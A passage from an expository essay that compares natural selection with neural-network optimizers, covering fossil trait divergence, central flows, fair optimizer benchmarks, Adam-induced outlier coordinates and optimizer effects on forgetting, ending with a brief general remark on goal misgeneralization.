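A trait with ten times the evolvability of another thus diverges about 2.9 times as much among populations and 2.3 times as much among species. Fossils don't preserve genes, so Holstad and colleagues estimated the evolvability of fossil traits as a third of their visible variance, a ratio they took from living species. Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues had reported a similar link in plants in *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* (2022).

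Drift could produce numbers like these, but divergence by drift should also accumulate over time, and in the data it doesn't. By the earlier formula for the covariance of drift, typical distances grow with the square root of evolvability, so 1% more evolvability gives 0.5% more divergence.

The problem with steady selection towards a fixed peak is instead its speed. Holstad and colleagues calculate that a trait with moderate evolvability needs only 29 generations of moderate selection to change by 5%, the median divergence in the fossil data, whereas the median gap between fossil samples is 35,115 years.

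They propose instead that the best trait value keeps moving back and forth within a limited range, and that less evolvable traits lag further behind it. If the best value has variance $V$ and changes at rate $a$, and the population closes in on it at rate $r$, the population's average has a variance of

$$D = \frac{V\,r}{r+a}$$

Raising $r$ from $a/10$ to $a$ makes the typical displacement 2.3 times as large, which is within the measured range. The formula also implies that evolvability stops mattering when $r$ is much larger than $a$.

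This is good evidence that genetic variation is linked to divergence, but weak evidence for the ridge, because their explanation has only one best value at any time. The covariance matrix matters because the population is always still moving toward that value, so the matrix again affects the path.

Holstad and colleagues didn't observe the moving peaks directly, and the causation could also be reversed. James Stroud, a biologist at Georgia Tech, suggests that selection toward moving peaks may itself increase genetic variation. In the fossil series, each 1% increase in a sample's evolvability predicts a 0.40% larger change to the next sample. That order favours Holstad and colleagues' interpretation, but Stroud's is still possible if selection on the same traits keeps changing for a long time.

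### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues, whose experiments on oscillation were discussed with Adam's step sizes, make the most detailed predictions about neural networks. They predict the smoothed path of a run on the full training data, including the part where the parameters oscillate.

Let $\bar\theta$ be the smoothed position, and suppose the parameters oscillate around it by a varying distance $z$ along the steepest direction, a unit vector $q$ with curvature $h$. The gradient at the actual position is approximately

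$$\nabla U(\bar\theta + zq) \approx \nabla U(\bar\theta) - zh\,q - \tfrac12 z^2\,\nabla h$$

The middle term produces the oscillation and averages to zero. The last term comes from the third derivatives of performance. It doesn't average to zero, because $z^2$ is never negative, and it pushes the parameters towards places with lower curvature. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $z^2$, the smoothed path follows

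$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = \eta\left(\nabla U - \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla h\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla h\cdot\nabla U}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}$$

The second formula uses the earlier observation that curvature stays near $2/\eta$ once it has climbed that far. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ makes the push towards lower curvature exactly cancel curvature's tendency to climb.

For example, let $U = \theta_1 + \theta_2 - \tfrac12\theta_1\theta_3^2$ with $\eta = 0.1$. The curvature in $\theta_3$ equals $\theta_1$, which rises by about 0.1 per step until it reaches $2/\eta = 20$. Then $\theta_3$ starts to oscillate. The formula gives $\sigma^2 = 2$, so the average slope in $\theta_1$ becomes $1 - \tfrac12\times 2 = 0$, and $\theta_1$ hovers around 20 while $\theta_2$ keeps rising by 0.1 per step. Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, both would keep rising.

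In general, several directions oscillate at once, and $\sigma^2$ becomes a matrix. Cohen and colleagues determine it from three requirements: no curvature rises past $2/\eta$, only directions at that limit oscillate, and the matrix is a valid covariance matrix.

They compared the resulting "central flow" with real runs of six kinds of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba models, on part of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task. The flow generally stayed close to the optimizer's parameters, and much closer than the simpler flow that ignores oscillation. It predicted the covariance of the oscillations as well as the loss curves mentioned earlier. The predictions became inaccurate in some conditions, and large learning rates, big spikes and components with sharp corners, such as ReLU, made them worse.

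The theory also explains how the learning rate affects which solution training reaches. Raising $\eta$ speeds up the flow and lowers the curvature limit $2/\eta$, which keeps training out of regions that a run with a smaller $\eta$ could enter. Two runs of plain gradient descent with different learning rates can therefore reach different solutions, even though both have $b = 0$ and a metric proportional to the identity.

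For RMSProp, Cohen and colleagues found that the metric often settles at a value that depends only on the current position. If each parameter's curvature is independent of the others, their rule reduces to

$$M = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta}{|g|},\ \frac{2}{h}\right)$$

for each parameter, where $g$ is the gradient on the smoothed path. Where that gradient is large, RMSProp takes sign steps. Where it is small, the curvature sets the step. When Cohen and colleagues removed the push towards low curvature from the RMSProp flow, the flow entered sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and made slower progress.

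On the smoothed path of plain gradient descent, the extra term $-\tfrac12\eta\sigma^2\nabla h$ has to go into the $b$ of Frank's form, $Mf+b$, although nobody added a bias to the optimizer. Frank's form doesn't provide a way to calculate this term. Calculating it required third derivatives, averaging over time, and the observed limit on curvature.

The central flow doesn't explain why curvature tends to rise during training, doesn't yet cover mini-batches, and is derived informally. It also takes more computation than running the optimizer, so it is useful for explaining a run rather than replacing it.

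### Where the Price equation comes in

None of the results on neural networks or linear models used the selection equation. Gunasekar and colleagues reasoned from which directions the inputs allow, Zhang and colleagues from Adam's update rule and the shape of the loss, and Cohen and colleagues from a Taylor expansion.

The biological predictions come closest to following from the Price equation, because Lande's equation multiplies the covariance matrix by the slope of fitness, and that product is the Price equation's selection term. To calculate in advance where on a ridge the birds should stop, a researcher has to measure the matrix and the slope, know the shape of the ridge, and assume that the matrix keeps its proportions. The Price equation supplies neither the shape nor the assumption. It also doesn't supply the model of how the best trait value moves, which Holstad and colleagues' explanation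 needs.

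## Testing predictions by changing one term of the optimizer

A programmer can change an optimizer's metric, momentum, weight decay or batch size and retrain the network. If one of these terms affects what kind of network training produces, the programmer should be able to predict the difference and check it.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose someone claims that Adam's metric makes networks forget old tasks more easily than SGD's does. They should write down the difference they expect before training, because two large networks always differ in some way and a long enough search will find a difference. Then they should change only the metric.

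Changing only one term takes care. Deleting momentum also cuts the learning rate unless the experimenter compensates. Comparisons between Adam and the matrix optimizer Muon often change several things at once. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the two runs may also differ in weight decay, learning rates or the normalization of attention layers.

Qi and colleagues instead propose varying the optimizer continuously through an exponent $p$. Any update matrix factors as $A\Sigma B^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the update's strength along each of its main directions. They use $A\Sigma^p B^\top$ as the step, which leaves the update unchanged at $p=1$ and gives Muon's step at $p=0$. Varying $p$ between 0 and 1 changes only how much the step evens out strong and weak directions.

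Each optimizer also needs its own learning rate. Signum's sign steps always move a parameter by $\eta$. When gradients are mostly noise, Adam's typical step is only about $\eta\sqrt{(1-u)/(1+u)}$, which is $0.23\eta$ for $u=0.9$ and $0.07\eta$ for $u=0.99$. At the same $\eta$, Signum's steps would therefore be about 4 or 14 times as long as Adam's, and the comparison would mostly measure the effect of step length. Consistent with this, *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reports that Signum's best learning rate fell as the decay rate rose in a language model with 20 million parameters.

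The networks should also reach about the same loss, since a network with a lower loss has usually learned more, and that alone could change its behaviour. But a faster optimizer reaches a given loss on less data, so networks matched on loss will have seen different amounts of text. It is safer to compare them twice, once at equal loss and once after equal amounts of training.

The experimenter should repeat each run with several random seeds to see how much networks differ when the optimizer stays the same. They should also measure something other than loss, because two networks with the same loss may differ in what they forget or in how much performance they lose when compressed.

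### How unequal tuning creates false differences

Even the simplest comparison, of how quickly two optimizers lower the loss, is often unreliable because the baseline is poorly tuned. Wen and colleagues, whose benchmark gave the modest speedups for Muon reported earlier, found that many papers had tested new optimizers against a poorly tuned AdamW, with settings taken from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. The twofold speedups that several of the papers claimed may therefore show no advantage over a well-tuned AdamW.

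Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers by varying one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then calculated how much data AdamW would need to reach each other optimizer's final loss. The largest speedup they found this way was 1.4 times.

Giving every optimizer the same settings wouldn't have been fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Small mistakes in tuning can also reverse a ranking. On a model with 520 million parameters, doubling SOAP's learning rate removed its advantage over Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces noise.

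Problems outside the optimizer can distort a comparison. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate before claiming a twofold speedup for Sophia, an optimizer that estimates curvature. But their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

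Careful benchmarks can still disagree. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars, but they report that *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars and another noise-reducing method, AdEMAMix, above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively with batches of 20,000 and 100,000. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which favours methods that average the noise away. If this explanation is right, changing the noise term reverses a comparison meant to test the metric.

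Extrapolating from small models is also risky. Wen and colleagues predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of data per parameter. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that Muon's advantage declines steadily with model size. It doesn't refute the prediction, because those models use only part of their parameters for each token and the smaller one trained on 3 trillion tokens.

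Frank's form didn't lead anyone to these results, since it fits all eleven optimizers and doesn't give a learning rate for any of them. However, speed did vary with the type of metric on models below 520 million parameters. Optimizers whose metric mixes the entries of a weight matrix were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while those that scale each entry separately averaged less than 1.2 times.

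### Why Adam should single out coordinates

A better test case starts from the earlier point that the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, whereas the direction of SGD's step doesn't. (If the gradient points at 30 degrees to the first axis, for example, a sign step goes at 45 degrees.)

The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from and adds to this stream through matrices that training can adjust freely. We could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a network that computes the same function, apart from a small effect of normalization. The architecture doesn't give any coordinate a different role from any other direction in the stream.

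Under SGD, training preserves this symmetry. If we rotate the starting weights by $Q$, the gradient becomes $Qg$ and the step becomes $\eta Qg$, so the rotated run stays a rotated copy of the original. Momentum and weight decay also preserve the symmetry, because rotating vectors before averaging or shrinking them gives the same result as rotating them afterwards. The mini-batch errors also rotate. Only Adam's metric breaks the symmetry, because it squares each coordinate separately.

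So if the coordinates of a trained transformer do stand out, Adam's metric is the first term to suspect.

### The search for the cause of outliers

Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out to explain this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, so Adam's role began as an explanation of a known fact rather than a prediction.

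Elhage and colleagues studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 at some point. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If features point in random directions, a token's coordinates should look Gaussian. A single coordinate of 20 among 1,279 Gaussian ones with a standard deviation of 1 raises the kurtosis to about 74. A random rotation would spread that 20 over all the coordinates, about 0.56 to each, and bring the kurtosis back to 3. When they rotated the model's activations this way, the kurtosis fell from far above 3 to almost exactly 3.

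They then tested two other explanations. One was layer normalization, which rescales the stream and gives each coordinate its own scale factor. When they replaced it with a version that uses one factor for all coordinates, the model performed just as well, and extreme values were as common as before or slightly more common.

The other was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But randomly rotating the finished model barely changed its loss of about 3.02, and changed it much less than using a different random seed did.

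Their most informative experiment put a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers throughout training. When every layer used the same rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but extreme values were as common in the layers' own coordinates, where Adam's scaling works, as in the ordinary model. This showed that the outliers were aligned with Adam's axes. When each layer had a different rotation, so that no two shared axes, only a slight excess of extreme values remained. The loss stayed essentially the same in both cases, so the experiment is a good example of networks that differ at matched loss.

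Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out alternatives without training a model with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus followed up on that comparison and reached the conclusion in their title, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Caples adds that SGD treats all directions alike, so a feature is extremely unlikely to line up with a coordinate by chance, but SGD doesn't act against outliers. Caples therefore guesses that outliers would persist if training switched from Adam to SGD partway through, which would be easy to test.

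Neither account explains how Adam's scaling produces the outliers. We can infer from axis dependence that coordinates can stand out under Adam and shouldn't under SGD, but not how many will stand out or how large they will get.

### Removing the outliers

Outliers cause trouble when developers compress a model by storing its numbers in 4 bits, which allow only 16 levels. If the levels have to cover the range from -20 to 20, they are almost 3 apart, and every value between about -1.4 and 1.4 rounds to zero.

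Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers by training with Muon. If the gradient is rotated, Muon's step rotates the same way, as SGD's does, so it doesn't favour the coordinate axes. Their full recipe also used a single scale factor in normalization and an extra matrix next to the embeddings that spreads large values over all coordinates. They kept Adam for the embeddings. The table compares three versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, and the scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

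| Training | Excess kurtosis | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon for every layer, standard network | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

The first and last models perform almost equally well before compression, but they are more than ten points apart after it. Park and colleagues also trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens. It scored 35.7 at 4 bits, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The recipe added 2% to the training time.

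Only the second row isolates the optimizer's effect, and its results are much less impressive. Replacing Adam with Muon cut excess kurtosis to a fifth but didn't improve the 4-bit score. Three other versions used Adam for the embeddings and Muon for the other layers, and left out one or both of the changes to the network. Their excess kurtosis ranged from 67 to 1,575, so using Muon in those layers doesn't guarantee low kurtosis.

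This fits with Elhage and colleagues' results if outliers have two sources and either is enough to produce them. The outliers stayed when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scale factors but kept Adam, and some stayed when Park and colleagues removed Adam but kept the separate scale factors. When either of two causes is enough, changing one term at a time makes each look weaker than it is. An experimenter who suspects this should also change both terms together, as Park and colleagues did.

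Kurtosis is also an imperfect predictor of how much accuracy a model loses when compressed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon in fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. On six of them, the models trained with Muon lost less accuracy at 4 bits. On four of those, they also had lower kurtosis. On another, an easy science quiz, the Muon model lost less accuracy even though its kurtosis was slightly higher.

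The central prediction came from the fact that Adam's metric scales each coordinate separately. Frank's form permits such a metric, but it also permits the metrics of SGD and Muon, and it gives no reason to expect the choice of metric to affect a network's activations.

### Taking Adam apart

Adam differs from SGD in both its momentum and its scaling, so a difference between the two doesn't tell us which part caused it. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained more than 1,300 language models to separate the parts. Their main comparison used models with 160 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens of text. They tuned the learning rate and decay rates of each method separately, then repeated the best settings with three seeds. Lower perplexity is better:

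| Optimizer | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 ± 0.21 |
| Signum (sign of the running average) | 23.23 ± 0.16 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 27.04 ± 0.34 |
| SGD with momentum, clipping each coordinate of the step | 33.40 ± 0.39 |
| Sign of the current gradient | 36.78 ± 0.57 |
| SGD with momentum, clipping the gradient's length | 37.76 ± 0.61 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 ± 5.14 |

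Limiting long steps improves SGD a lot, and limiting each coordinate separately improves it more. Signum, which gives every coordinate the same step size, closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. This percentage makes Signum look closer to Adam than it is, because plain SGD does so badly here. Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training, a bigger difference than Wen and colleagues found between AdamW and most of the optimizers they compared it with.

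How much does momentum contribute? Adding it to sign steps lowers perplexity by 13.55, while adding it to RMSProp lowers it by only 5.18. The scaling's memory likewise contributes 9.74 without momentum but 1.37 with it. Frank's form puts momentum in the bias and the scaling in the metric, but the terms interact so strongly that neither has a contribution of its own. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. Removing the memory from Adam's scaling while keeping momentum would give $m_t/|g_t|$, which becomes enormous whenever the current gradient is close to zero. Signum divides by $|m_t|$ instead.)

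Orvieto and Gower tested several other explanations for Adam's lead over Signum and found little support for them. Varying the constant $c$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$ made no clear difference, and neither did bias correction. Adam also kept its lead on a different data set without weight decay. With shorter training sequences, the lead shrank to 0.7 points.

They also found that Adam performs close to its best when its two decay rates are equal. At several batch sizes, setting $u = s$ gave a perplexity within 0.3 points of that from the best choice of $s$.

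In Balles and Hennig's formula, the noise estimate $v_t - m_t^2$ shortens Adam's sign steps. When Adam's two decay rates are equal, this estimate equals $u$ times the running average of $(m_{t-1}-g_t)^2$, the squared difference between the previous momentum and the new gradient. Orvieto and Gower proved that such an expression exists only if the decay rates are equal.

If shortening the steps helped only because it softens the sign function, a constant in place of the noise estimate should have worked as well. But a constant gave Signum little or no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from shortening steps by different amounts for different parameters and at different times.

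The prediction came from a property of Adam's metric that Frank's form makes harder to see. Frank puts $u$ in the bias and $s$ in the metric, as if a designer could choose them separately. The experiments suggest that they should be chosen together, because they estimate the mean and the spread of the same gradients.

### Similar loss, different networks

The evidence on whether optimizers affect behaviour at matched loss is mixed, and some of the best-controlled results show no effect. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, the relation between training loss and loss on new text was roughly the same for every optimizer, so none generalized noticeably better than the others. Models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon, although Muon reached a slightly lower loss.

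Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should look at other properties, such as forgetting. They reason that a gradient treats each parameter as if the others stayed fixed, so several parameters may move to correct the same error, overshoot together, and disturb what the network had already learned. A metric with off-diagonal entries can account for how one parameter's move changes another's gradient. Training with such a metric should therefore waste less movement, use fewer dimensions for each task, and cause less forgetting.

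Pascanu and colleagues tested this with small networks on handwritten digits. In one experiment, a network learned three tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from identical weights, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Shampoo, whose metric has off-diagonal entries, performed best across all the tasks at the end of training, and the network it trained used fewer dimensions in its internal representation.

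The other experiment trained a network on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on. After the last pair, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on that pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still classified some of the earlier digits correctly. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

Both results agree with the prediction, which came from a property of the metric. But Pascanu and colleagues present them almost as thought experiments, and they didn't match the loss. In the first experiment, they stopped each task when its test error was lowest, which is a reasonable substitute. In the second, each optimizer trained for one pass over each pair, so differences in speed could explain part of the result.

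*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) studies a similar question in language models with 30 to 600 million parameters. It tunes the learning rates of Muon and AdamW separately for each model size and amount of data, then fine-tunes the best model from each. It compares whole frontiers, which measure how much a model must forget to learn a given amount. The gap between the optimizers changes sign with the amount of pretraining data, so a general claim that one optimizer's networks forget less is unsafe even for a single pair of optimizers. Neither Frank's form nor a known property of the two metrics predicts this reversal.

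Optimizers may also differ in which facts a model learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon learns associations that are rare in the training data better than Adam does. Muon's metric gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a common association contributes to a layer's gradient with strength 100 and a rare one with strength 1, along separate directions. SGD changes the first a hundred times as fast, whereas Muon changes both at the same rate. Adam can even them out only if they involve different entries of the weight matrix. A lower average loss could partly reflect better knowledge of rare facts, so this finding also needs checking at matched loss.

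The most deliberate use of a metric is to make networks sparse, with most weights close to zero. An existing method, power-propagation, trains a parameter $\phi$ and uses $\theta = \phi\,|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$ as the weight, with $\alpha$ above 1. Pascanu and colleagues point out that changing the optimizer instead gives the same effect. For small steps, the chain rule gives a metric proportional to

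$$|\theta|^{\,2-2/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the metric is proportional to the size of the weight, as it was with $x = p^2$ in the one-equation example. A weight of 0.0001 then moves ten thousand times as slowly as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights stay small unless they are needed to lower the loss, and a developer can later delete them with little effect on the network's performance. The method loses much of its effect under ordinary Adam, whose scaling undoes the difference in speed. This metric was chosen to produce small weights that can be deleted, even though it slows training.

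Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that there is little reason to change the optimizer if a change to the network can do the same job. They answer that one approach may be easier than the other, and that someone fine-tuning a finished model often can't change its architecture but can still choose how to train it.

Changes to the bias can also matter, as in Han and colleagues' experiments on weight decay and fine-tuning, but they got their result by varying $\lambda$, not by testing a prediction based on Frank's form.

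None of these studies measured behaviour that bears directly on safety, such as deception or willingness to follow harmful instructions. The closest measures were forgetting and survival under compression. Forgetting could matter because developers often add safety training late and users may then fine-tune the model again. But these experiments didn't test whether safety training survives better under one optimizer than another.

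### Does the choice matter to conclusions about AI?

People who reason from natural selection to AI often treat SGD, momentum and Adam as interchangeable because they doubt that such details can affect their conclusions. Others reply that whether a detail matters depends on the conclusion, and that researchers wouldn't keep inventing optimizers if the differences were trivial.

The choice between SGD and Adam clearly matters for claims about how well a model of a given size will perform, since a language model with a perplexity of 54 is very different from one with a perplexity of 22. The choice among well-tuned modern optimizers matters much less, at least for average benchmark scores.

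The choice of optimizer also matters for claims about a network's internal structure. Adam, which is used to train most large language models, produces outlier coordinates in the residual stream, with extreme values. In the simple model of evolution discussed earlier, mutations are equally likely in every direction, so no coordinate should stand out. That is right for SGD, with or without momentum, but someone who reasoned from selection alone and treated the optimizers as equivalent would wrongly expect the same of Adam.

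Some conclusions require much less detail about the optimizer. A common argument is that selecting systems for achieving a goal doesn't guarantee that they will pursue that goal in new situations. This argument still holds when the optimizer changes, because it requires only that several solutions do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. In the one-equation example, SGD and momentum stopped at one point on the line of perfect solutions and Adam stopped at another, and none of them included information about which point the designer would have preferred.

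A stronger version predicts which goal a system will acquire, or how likely a harmful one is. This prediction has to take the optimizer into account, because the optimizer helps determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. The experiments on forgetting, rare facts and outliers make it plausible that the optimizer affects goals, but they don't show the size or direction of that effect. Testing it would require training networks to the same loss with different optimizers, then measuring their behaviour in the same way in situations that the training data didn't cover.
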